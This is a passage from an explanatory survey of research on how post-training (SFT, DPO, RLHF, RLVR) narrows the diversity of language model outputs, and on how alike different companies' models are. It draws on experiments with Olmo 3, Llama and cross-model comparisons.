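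The researchers sampled pairs of responses from two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, to check whether reference models are lopsided enough for this to happen. The reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is part of the reason, because a text's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. If each word has a probability of one half, adding ten words makes a text about a thousand times less likely.

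That weakens the test as evidence about variety. The exact wording of a long answer that recommends coffee may be very improbable, even though thousands of similar answers also recommend coffee. The odds between two particular texts are therefore weak evidence of the odds between two kinds of answer. The evidence for the effect of β is stronger. In their standard RLHF runs on Llama-2-7B, the entropy of the outputs fell from 1.05 at β = 1 to 0.92 at β = 0.1, the direction the formula predicts.

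How much it matters that a model matches the spread of people's preferences depends on how the model is used. Suppose 51 percent of people prefer tea, 49 percent prefer coffee, and each person gets one suggestion. A model that always says tea pleases 51 percent of them. A model that says tea 51 percent of the time and coffee 49 percent, without knowing who wants which, pleases 50.02 percent. Matching preferences is worth more when one person reads many answers, or when somebody uses the model to learn what a population thinks. Disagreement is common enough for this to matter. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23 and 37 percent even with trained labellers.

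### Raters who prefer typical text

All of this takes the rewards as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the people who supply the preferences. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, they will prefer conventional answers to equally good unusual ones. The researchers call this typicality bias and write the reward as

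r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α ln π_ref(y|x) + noise

where r_true is how good the answer really is. They use the base model's probability as the measure of how typical a text is, and α is the weight that raters give to it.

They estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

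Adding this reward to the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ × exp(r_true(x,y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature. Suppose answers A, B and C are equally good, and without typicality bias their probabilities would stay at 50, 30 and 20 percent. If α equals β, the power γ is 2, and the probabilities become roughly 65, 25 and 10 percent. If α is five times β, A gets 95 percent. The bias favors some equally good answers over others, so it matters most for jokes, stories and other requests with many good answers.

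The HelpSteer test leaves some doubt about whether this is a bias. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organized, and clear writing may also be more predictable. Some of the estimated α could therefore reflect real quality that the correctness rating missed. But if it is a bias, collecting more ratings will not remove it. Skobelev and colleagues point out that even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve it, since that reward would accurately reflect what raters like.

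### What each account predicts

The four accounts are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose that before training, a model gives two equally good answers in a ratio of 60 to 40, along with some bad answers.

| Account | Main assumption | Ratio of the good answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GX-Chen and colleagues | Training reaches the KL-regularized optimum | 60:40 |
| Xiao and colleagues | As above, and people are evenly split between the two | 60:40 |
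| Sinha and colleagues | Gradient training on reward, with no penalty | 83:17 when bad answers fall from 50 to 1 percent |
| *Verbalized Sampling* | Training reaches the optimum, and raters favour typical text (α = β) | 69:31 |

GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula as Xiao and colleagues, but with a different goal. GX-Chen's group wants all good answers to be about equally likely, while Xiao's wants the probabilities of answers to match the spread of human preferences. The two goals could conflict on a question where 90 percent of people agree.

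The feedback loop and typicality bias both make a model's most common answers even more common. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can help distinguish them, because a program checks the answers and gives no extra reward for familiarity. Typicality bias can't explain narrowing there unless it was already in the data from an earlier stage. The models that chose between 1 and 2 were rewarded without any human judgment, so their collapse is evidence for something like the feedback loop. In preference tuning, both could contribute.

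### Imitation without a reward

A model can also become narrower without reward training. In supervised fine-tuning, prediction error is smallest when the model gives answers in the same proportions as the examples. If 90 percent of the examples resemble A, 8 percent B and 2 percent C, a model that learns them perfectly will have an effective number of about 1.5, almost as narrow as the result of reward training at β = 0.1. If the examples were evenly divided among the three, the same training would raise the effective number to 3.

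Skobelev and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models were sometimes less and sometimes more varied than the human answers they learned from, depending on the model and the dataset. Fine-tuning could move diversity closer to the human level by raising or lowering it.

How much diversity a model loses therefore depends heavily on the source of its examples. Karouzos and colleagues studied a version of Olmo 3 that learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, and it lost more diversity at this stage than a sibling trained on broader data. Narrow training data can make outputs alike even when no one is optimizing for measured quality, just as a forester who sows seed from only a few trees gets a uniform stand without measuring timber.

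Rewards may still have shaped the examples, because the two models that wrote those solutions had themselves been through post-training. *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that even models without RLHF end up imitating ChatGPT's narrowness, because people use ChatGPT so widely to write and rate training data. Some developers also bring rewards into imitation training by having a model write many answers, keeping the ones that score well, and training the model to imitate those. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this as an approximate way of aiming for a reward-based target.

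### Forward and reverse KL

Many researchers explain the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning by the direction of the KL divergence, whose value depends on which distribution comes first. Suppose the target is an even split between two answers, and a model gives only one of them. The reverse KL, KL(model‖target), is finite, at ln 2 (about 0.69), because the target also gives the model's one answer. The forward KL, KL(target‖model), is infinite, because the model never gives an answer that the target gives half the time.

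Reverse KL therefore has a reputation for "mode seeking", or settling on one kind of answer, and forward KL for covering every kind. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL from the examples to the model, while reward training with the usual penalty minimizes the reverse KL from the model to π*. In RLVR, a model often gets better at single attempts but worse at pass@k, which *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes partly to mode-seeking reverse KL.

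GX-Chen and colleagues think the usual explanation puts too much weight on the direction of the divergence. That explanation holds when a model is too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. A flexible model can match the target exactly, which makes both divergences zero. In their simulations, flexible models recovered all the peaks with either divergence. They argue that if the trained model gives only one answer, it is probably because π* itself has only one peak.

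A developer can also reverse the penalty, using KL(π_ref‖π). The optimum then becomes

π(y|x) = β × π_ref(y|x) / (Λ − r(x,y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.1, the three answers from the start would have probabilities of 0.84, 0.12 and 0.04, an effective number of 1.7 instead of 1.4. At β = 0.001, A would have 99.8 percent. So a forward penalty keeps more variety at the same β, but a weak one still allows almost complete collapse. If rewards are equal, it leaves the odds where they started, just as the reverse penalty does.

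*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that switching between the forward and reverse penalties is equivalent to changing the rewards. In the example at β = 0.1, the forward penalty has the same optimum as a reverse penalty with the reward gap between A and B reduced from 0.2 to about 0.15, and the gap between B and C from 0.2 to about 0.06. Developers don't always want more variety. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that the reverse penalty worked better for training on mathematics, probably because the forward penalty kept the model's answers more varied than was useful.

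### The forester's calculation

A developer who maximizes reward alone faces the same problem as a forester who maximizes timber alone. Suppose each hectare of an estate would yield 10 units of wood if planted with spruce, 7 with beech and 5 with oak. Planting spruce on every hectare gives the highest total yield, and would do so even if beech yielded 9.9 units. Planting only spruce is the correct solution because the calculation gives no value to variety.

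A KL penalty is like a fee for every change to an existing woodland. The fee would slow the conversion to spruce, but it would protect whatever was already growing there, so an owner who inherited a spruce plantation would have to pay to plant beech.

Maximizing a single metric can still produce a varied landscape if sites differ. Spruce may do best on a cool hillside and oak on warm clay, so a forester who maximizes timber site by site will plant both. Reward training also works request by request, so a model's answers to different questions can stay very different while its answers to any one question become alike. Each answer may also look better than before. *Generative AI mode collapse* gives this as a reason the problem persists, since casual users see the improvement and the loss of variety shows only across many outputs.

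The comparison with forestry fails in one important way. Trees affect one another's growth, as the Chinese planting experiment showed, so even a forester who cares only about timber can go wrong by relying on the yields of pure stands. The forester could discover the mistake from timber records of mixed stands. A poem's score doesn't depend on the model's other poems, so no one could ever discover a mistake of that kind from records of the average score.

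## Experiments that trace diversity through each training stage

Researchers can find out which part of post-training makes a model's answers alike by testing the model before and after each stage. The best-known early account of the problem, which wasn't based on such tests, was wrong about the cause.

### A wrong diagnosis in 2022

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus compared two OpenAI models: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When janus asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied each time, in almost the same words, that the question had no single answer. It often gave the next word a probability above 99 percent. When janus asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci's probabilities were fairly even, with 42 slightly more likely, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured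 97. Janus also rewrote part of the reply about bugs and let the model continue. It usually returned to much the same ending, once word for word.

Raising the sampling temperature did not bring the variety back. At 1.4 the replies barely changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense. Changing the prompt sometimes worked better. When janus had the model imitate a Python interpreter, the random numbers became much more evenly distributed.

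The post's original title attributed the behaviour to RLHF. Janus then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002, and added a correction at the top. According to OpenAI's later documentation, the model was trained by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model-written answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Ratings therefore helped select the examples, but the model only learned to imitate them. Janus also points to other models in which RLHF did seem to cause the same behaviour, so the correction does not rule out RLHF as a cause.

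### SFT and RLHF on the same model

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made the comparison that the post lacked. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries, and used it to train the fine-tuned model further with RLHF. Each version wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

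The RLHF model's summaries of any one post were much less varied than the SFT model's, in both wording and meaning. On the NLI measure, which detects contradictions, the two models hardly differed. The pattern was the same in five sizes of another model, OPT. Some of this similarity is desirable, since every summary of a post should report the same events.

Kirk and colleagues also took one summary of each post and measured how varied the summaries were as a group. The RLHF model's summaries were only slightly less varied than the SFT model's. Because the posts were all different, even this small gap suggests that RLHF had moved the model somewhat toward a single style across posts.

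The reward model's preferences were apparently not enough to create that style. The researchers had the SFT model write 16 summaries of a post and used the reward model to pick the best one. Across different posts, the winners were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries. With GPT-4 as the judge, they also beat human-written summaries more often than the RLHF model's summaries did. So the same reward model improved the summaries without giving them a uniform style when it was used only to choose among finished ones. The drawback is that each answer takes as much computing as generating 16.

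Two other results are harder to explain. In early tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspect their measures were at fault, because these suit short texts better than long answers. And when they raised the KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point, the model's summaries became worse and less varied. Xiao and colleagues later saw the opposite effect on diversity, as the formula for the optimum predicts, but Kirk's runs may have ended far from that optimum.

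Kirk and colleagues measured how much diversity RLHF removed from a model that had already been through SFT, so their experiment doesn't show how much SFT had removed. Later researchers attributed the loss to different stages. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that SFT and reward-based training affect diversity differently, depending on whether it is measured in next-word predictions or whole outputs. Karouzos and colleagues cite one study on stories that found the steepest drop at DPO, and one on reasoning problems that traced the loss to SFT.

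### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish the training data and a copy of the model after every stage. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, from news summaries and mathematics to stories and contested moral questions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt.

The versions belong to three lineages that start from the same base model. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their training began with SFT on worked solutions from two other models, followed by DPO on about 200,000 pairs of answers and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three kinds of training, but their SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including three generations of GPT models. The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and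 DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity was left after each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

Think lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity at SFT and only 4 percent at DPO. Instruct lost 38 percent at SFT and 23 percent at DPO. By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model contained about 3.4 distinct kinds on average, while 16 answers from either finished model contained about 1.8.

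In Think, nearly all the loss of diversity came from imitation. Reinforcement learning, the stage that most directly maximizes a metric, restored a little. If pursuing a score were the main cause of narrowing, reinforcement learning should have caused the most loss and imitation little.

The Instruct models provide stronger evidence that preference tuning reduces diversity. Their diversity fell most during DPO on tasks where SFT had left plenty of variety. On one set of news summaries, semantic diversity fell from 0.28 to 0.08. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO has the most effect when the model distinguishes sharply between the better and worse answers in a pair. A model that has already narrowed distinguishes less between them, so DPO changes it less. By this account, DPO looks harmless in the Think models only because SFT had already reduced their diversity.

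Training with a checkable reward can also sharply reduce the diversity of a model's outputs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the last stage of Instruct's training cut diversity from 0.14 to 0.08, a loss equal to 37 percent of the base model's diversity. The researchers attribute this loss to the reward concentrating probability on the most common way of getting the right answer. The feedback loop described by Sinha and colleagues would have the same effect.

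### What RL-Zero can and cannot tell us

RL-Zero's 93 percent is weak evidence that rewards do little harm, because these models also improved very little. On GSM8K, they solved between 50 and 61 percent of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for Think. On IFEval, which tests formatting instructions that a program can check, they scored 49 percent and Think scored 79 percent. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Training that leaves answers about as good as before has probably not changed the model much in other ways either, so we can't infer much from this comparison about what more intensive reward training would do.

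The differences among the RL-Zero models are more informative. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99 percent of the base model's diversity, and the model rewarded for passing code tests kept 88 percent. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that more specific rewards reduce diversity more. This is plausible but still a guess, because there were only one or two models for each kind of reward.

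The averages also hide a discrepancy between two measures of diversity. On Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models lost about half their semantic diversity, but their Vendi scores fell only from 2.2 to between 2.0 and 2.1. The finished Think model shows the same discrepancy on that task. Although both measures use the same embeddings, the conclusion drawn from these answers would depend on which one was calculated.

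### Which examples the model imitates

The 38 percent loss of diversity given for Instruct's SFT stage needs a correction because it is measured against the base model. The stage started from Think's SFT model, which had kept only 38 percent of the base model's diversity. This second round of imitation therefore raised diversity from 38 to 62 percent of the base level.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the breadth of the examples, and recommend against learning from only one or two teacher models. They say that Think's SFT model was less varied than Instruct's on all 15 tasks, but their figures show this on only 13. Instruct's was less varied on IFEval and on WildBench, a set of real user requests. The two sets of examples also differed in other ways, as Instruct's left out the written reasoning and included calls to software tools. Isolating the effect of breadth would require training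 two copies of the same model on data that differed only in breadth.

The researchers tested a rival explanation, that Think's answers are alike because the model reasons before it answers. They blocked the reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning passage. Accuracy dropped by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on harder geometry problems, and they report that no diversity returned. Their figures support this for most tasks, but on summaries of Reddit posts, diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. It also rose on both sets of news summaries. Quality fell steeply on one of the news sets, so some of the added variety was probably bad summaries.

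These results all come from one family of small models at a single temperature. Six of the 15 tasks, including IFEval and HumanEval (a set of short programming problems), also overlap noticeably with the training data, so the models may repeat answers on those tasks because they memorized them.

### Fine-tuning toward human variety

Skobelev and colleagues tested the effect of examples more directly by fine-tuning models on many people's answers to three opinion surveys, two from the United States and one international. The prompt described a demographic group, such as women of a certain age and region, and asked the model to pick a survey answer as a member of that group. The researchers then compared how often answers repeated among the model's responses and among those of real people in the group.

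Before fine-tuning, three of the four small models typically repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as much as people do, so they offered between a third and two-thirds as many effective choices. The fourth started close to the human level, but a small amount of fine-tuning made it more repetitive, reaching 2.2 times the human level on one survey. With more than about 3,000 fine-tuning examples, all four models were within 10 percent of the human level on all three surveys.

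The researchers also fine-tuned the models on programs that people had submitted to a coding site. This time two models started out less varied than the human programs and two more varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning moved all four ratios toward 1. Some of the extra variety it removed was probably error, because the human programs had all passed the site's tests while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

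A small mathematical result explains why this works. If C is the chance that two answers match, p the human distribution and q the model's, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

SFT reduces the KL divergence on the right-hand side, so with enough data the model's chance of a match must approach that of people. If people choose equally among four answers, C(p) is 0.25. If the divergence is 0.01, the model's chance of a match must then lie between 0.15 and 0.35, or between 2.9 and 6.7 effective answers.

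The theory also explains why too little data can narrow a model. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, but models fitted to two small random samples learn splits of 60 to 40 and 40 to 60. The models are right on average, but two answers drawn from the same model match 52 percent of the time, instead of 50. Such sampling noise always increases repetition, though a model that starts with its probability spread too widely can still repeat itself less than people do. Skobelev and colleagues checked this by training 10,000 very small models on each of two artificial languages, and found both too much repetition and too little.

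So imitation does not inherently make answers alike, and Think's large loss of diversity at SFT was not inevitable. But the survey models learned from thousands of people who had answered the same questions, and nobody has a comparable collection of human answers to most of what people ask a chatbot.

### Wrong answers removed and right answers lost

On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could separate the loss of varied mistakes, which is harmless, from the loss of variety among correct answers. For example, if diversity fell by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.16 among correct ones, they would count 80 percent of the loss as genuine narrowing.

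| Task | Share of the loss that was genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable formats) | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| MBPP (basic programming problems) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | under 10% |

The spread probably depends largely on what each task counts as correct. An answer passes IFEval if it meets demands such as a required format, so two correct answers can differ in nearly everything else. Correct HumanEval programs must do the same thing, so variety comes mainly from mistakes. These percentages also depend on how well the embeddings detect differences between programs. When the researchers compared the structure of correct programs instead, they found Think's solutions noticeably more uniform than those of the base and RL-Zero models.

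The right answers that remain are very similar. On GSM8K, about 8.5 of the base model's 16 answers to a problem were right, and these had a Vendi score of 1.7. The finished models got about 15 right, with scores between 1.3 and 1.6. Since the score tends to rise with the number of answers, the real gap in diversity is probably somewhat larger. This hardly matters for mathematics homework, but it matters more to a developer who samples many answers in the hope that one will succeed where the others fail.

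Diversity fell most on easy problems. After SFT, Think kept 36 percent of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, where it got 92 percent of the problems right, and 54 percent on geometry problems, where it got half right. Part of the diversity that remains on hard tasks may therefore be a sign that the model has not yet learned to solve them.

Diversity fell most on questions that have no agreed answer. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and controversial topics, Think lost 78 percent of the base model's semantic diversity. Its answers still contradicted one another fairly often by the NLI measure, while Instruct's mostly did not. The researchers could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected a range of opinions or confusion.

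### Better stories of fewer kinds

Creative writing is the closest match to Scott's plantations, because the output improved by the chosen measure while becoming less varied. For short story prompts, the base model's 16 stories had a Vendi score of 6.9, while both finished models scored about 2.6. GPT-4.1 mini, used as a judge, picked the finished models' stories over the base model's more than 97 percent of the time.

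The base model was easy to beat, though, since its stories repeated the same phrases far more often than the finished models' stories did. Much of the finished models' advantage may have come from writing a coherent story at all, which does not require giving up two-thirds of the plots. RL-Zero kept all of the base model's variety, but its stories were no better. No version of Olmo 3 in the experiment wrote stories that were both good and as varied as the base model's, so the results cannot show whether the improvement in quality depended on the loss of variety.

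Shypula and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion from similar evidence. They compared base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning versions of Llama models with either 70 billion parameters or at most 8 billion. They collected 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended programming tasks and measured how varied the working ones were. Preference-tuned models, which include DPO and reinforcement learning, scored higher on this measure than base and SFT models. The advantage over SFT was large for reinforcement learning, but too small to be statistically clear for DPO alone.

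Among working programs, those from the preference-tuned models were more repetitive than those from the SFT models. The preference-tuned models still produced more distinct working programs because many more of their programs worked. Suppose 10 of an SFT model's 32 programs run and 9 of those are distinct, while 24 of a preference-tuned model's 32 programs run and 15 are distinct. The second model produces more duplicates, but it also gives the user six more distinct programs.

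This defence of preference tuning depends on how many programs the user samples. Someone who can easily run thousands of programs might do better to sample them from the more varied model and discard the failures. Shypula and colleagues tested only 32 at a time, and they note that some kinds of model may stop producing new programs sooner than others.

For stories, the answer depends on how much weight quality gets. Shypula and colleagues score a pair of stories by multiplying their two quality ratings by how different the stories are. Two stories rated 0.9 with a difference of 0.3 score 0.24, while two rated 0.5 with a difference of 0.5 score 0.13. The preference-tuned models clearly beat the SFT models on this score, although the same judge model rated their stories as more alike when quality was ignored. Karouzos and colleagues also found higher quality and less diversity in the tuned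 models' stories, but did not combine the two into one score. The tuned model is the better choice for a reader who wants one good story, but may not be for an editor who needs a varied set for an anthology.

### Several views in one answer

A model's answers could also become more alike because each one contains more variety. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, looked for this by comparing the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version. They sampled five answers to each of 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history was.

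The chat model was less varied by the usual test, vocabulary overlap. On the controversial questions, the overlap between two of its answers averaged 0.36, compared with 0.17 for the base model. But its answers were also far longer, averaging 412 words instead of 37. Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the answers by position. The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model mostly presented both sides, and did so consistently. A single chat model answer therefore usually included both views, which might also appear across five answers from the base model.

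Lake and colleagues then checked whether post-training had removed useful information. GPT-4 rated how fully a chat answer covered the information in each base-model answer, and how helpful the base-model answer was. The base-model answers that were covered least tended to be unhelpful, and one was a block of computer data instead of a reply. They conclude that post-training mostly discarded unhelpful material.

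They also tried to reproduce the chat model's behaviour by prompting the base model instead of training it. With a few example answers and some hints about the wording, the base model gave answers that resembled the chat model's about as closely as the chat model's resembled one another. This suggests that post-training selects from what a base model can already produce and adds little that is new.

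The finding is strongest for questions where a balanced summary is the best reply. It does not carry over to stories, because a single story cannot include the content of four others. Even for questions, a model can cover both sides by default, as text-davinci-002 did when asked whether bugs are real, a question with only one side. Another chat model judged what counted as helpful, and it may favor the kind of answer Llama 2 Chat gives.

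Karouzos and colleagues think both camps are partly right, and that how far each is right varies by task. Their figures support this for tasks with checkable answers. For opinions and advice, it depends on which of the missing answers someone would have wanted, and the researchers in these experiments did not ask users that directly.

### Losing the ability to take the other side

A narrow range of answers does less harm if users can get others by asking. The American corn crop recovered quickly after the 1970 blight because seed companies still had parent lines that were not especially vulnerable to it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether models can similarly still give other answers when asked.

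The researchers used questions about everyday decisions in which two reasonable actions reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six such pairs of values, they fine-tuned one copy of a model toward one side and another copy toward the other. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama-3.1. During training, they checked which side each copy favoured when the prompt specified neither, and whether it could still follow an instruction to favour either side.

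As the researchers intended, the models soon chose the trained side most of the time. With SFT, they chose it on nearly all the test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. They also chose it on questions about work and family, which the training had left out.

With all three methods, the models also became steadily worse at taking the opposite side when prompted to, although they had all been good at this before training. In the DPO and RLHF runs, the decline was greater when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker. The decline came later when models answered in their own words. Some that no longer picked the opposing option from a list could still argue for it in free text, until further training weakened that ability too.

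Dierking and colleagues tested whether the models were unable or unwilling to take the other side. They gave the models a description of one value and asked which of the two actions matched it. In most cases where a model failed to follow an instruction, it also failed this simpler test, so refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

SFT had the same effect as RLHF and DPO, which is further evidence that the effect does not require rewards. The training signals were all designed to push in one direction, whereas a real assistant learns from examples and preferences about many things at once. The experiment therefore shows one way the ability can disappear, but it does not measure how much of it ordinary chatbots have lost.

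The loss was also easy to reverse. The researchers took the Llama-3.1 models that had almost completely lost the ability and briefly trained them to match actions with values on both sides. The models then followed instructions to take either side over 90 percent of the time, up from near zero, and mostly kept the trained side as their default. The matching questions and the instructions used similar wording, which may have inflated the recovery. Still, a developer who tests for this loss can apparently repair much of it without starting again, whereas exhausted forest soil does not recover so quickly.

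## How alike different companies' models are

Someone who keeps getting the same answer from one chatbot can try another company's. That helps only if the two models have narrowed toward different answers. Researchers have tested this by sending the same requests to many models. They mostly find that the answers resemble one another, but they disagree about how much.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

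Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, ran the test that most later tests build on. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4 and picked 100 of them, such as requests for a motto or a product description. They tested more than 70 models, sampling 50 answers to each request, and describe 25 in detail. They measured similarity with sentence embeddings, which give identical answers a score of 1 and answers to unrelated requests a score between 0.1 and 0.2.

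When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. It was 0.81 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which is from a Chinese company. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto word for word, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Because both models come from one company, the motto isn't evidence that different companies' models are converging.

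Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request from the 25 models and took the 50 most similar. On average, those 50 came from about eight models, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own way of answering. In the best-known example, they asked for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers formed two visible groups, one calling time a river and the other a weaver.

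### A stricter comparison

Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a format, so they look more alike than answers to unrelated requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore searched answers from 43 of the original models for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. The least similar pairs of models in *Artificial Hivemind* scored about 0.71, so their answers were no more alike than answers with different ideas tend to be.

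This comparison accounts for only part of the repetition. Between 20 and 32 percent of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61 percent of the same-model pairs that Jiang and colleagues sampled with a method meant to increase variety. The count of eight models is less striking than it looks, because 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models.

Schaeffer and colleagues then had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90 percent of the 2,150 original answers they had and weaving in only 3 percent, so the two groups described the answers poorly. This correction makes the models look more alike on this one request. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tried, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus. Nobody had collected human answers to the same request. When Schaeffer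 and colleagues tried to collect some online, they suspected that language models had written most of the replies.

### Models compared with people

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, did compare models' answers with people's. They gave 23 models that anyone can download 390 requests in 13 languages, taken from a public collection in which about three volunteers had answered each request. Using the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues, they found an average similarity of 0.86 between two answers from the same model, 0.75 between answers from different models and 0.66 between answers from different people. Asking two models therefore gives a user more variety than asking one model twice, but less than asking two people.

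The models' answers were more alike than the volunteers' in every language except Basque. Some small models wrote gibberish in languages they handled badly, which made their answers look varied. A bigger concern is that the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', and longer texts on one topic may have more in common. Cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the result for repetition within a model, but Davey and colleagues did not repeat this check for similarity between models.

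Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, avoided much of this problem by using three short-answer psychological tests of creativity. The Alternative Uses Task asks for unusual uses of an object such as a fork. Forward Flow asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each suggested by the one before. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. Higher scores mean more originality or variety. Wenger and Kenett gave the tests to 22 models and 102 people, but used only seven models in the main comparison, each from a different company.

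| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variety, models | Variety, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Forward Flow | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Divergent Association | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The models scored slightly higher for originality on two tests and people did on the third, but the models' answers were less varied on all three. Originality was measured as the distance between an answer and the starting object, or between the words in one respondent's list, and variety as the distance between different respondents' answers. If all seven models listed the same ten unrelated words, every list would score high for originality, but the variety among them would be zero.

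The form of the answers accounts for some of the gap in variety between models and people. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses for an object, the gap halved, from 0.28 to 0.14. They also found almost the same variety among five of Meta's Llama models (0.441) as among the models from different companies (0.445). With so few models, the test could easily have missed a real difference, but it gives no sign that switching companies adds much more variety than switching between one company's models.

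### Similar content, different style

Most of these results use embedding similarity, and another measure can lead to a different conclusion. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 279 requests using 25 measures. The models were most alike when measured by embedding similarity and least alike in how they began and ended their answers. Two models' closing phrases differed almost as often as those of two answers picked at random from the whole collection.

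Human ratings suggest that embeddings are not the best measure of how similar two answers are in meaning. Eight annotators rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning. Their ratings correlated at 0.42 with embedding similarity and at 0.61 with a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence.

Fifteen of the models came from five families, with one model from each family for 2024, 2025 and 2026. Whether the families grew more alike over those years depends on the measure:

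| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of whole answers | −10% |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | +10% |
| Overlapping sequences of words | +1% |
| Use of lists | −40% |
| Answer length | +32% |
| Closing phrases | +169% |

The trend was clearer within each model. Of the 22 measures that changed significantly, 17 showed models repeating themselves more. A user could easily notice the growing differences in style but miss the similarity in content.

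These figures, published in November 2026, come from small or lightweight models that companies released by about the middle of that year. Schaeffer and colleagues tested some larger commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On requests for metaphors, the average similarity among a single model's responses was 0.805, about the level Jiang and colleagues had reported for older models. The companies' newest models may behave differently.

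### Model answers and web search

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) counted facts and opinions instead of comparing whole texts. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, wording each request in 200 ways. They split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated an effective number of claims for each topic. For comparison, they did the same with up to 40 pages from a Google search.

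The search pages contained an effective 3,110 claims per topic, and the most varied model, GPT-5, produced 2,621. The average model answering from memory produced about 940, and giving a model search results added roughly 660. Newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Qwen, and smaller models made more varied claims than larger ones. Wright and colleagues did not check whether the claims were true, so some of the smaller models' extra variety could come from a wider range of mistakes.

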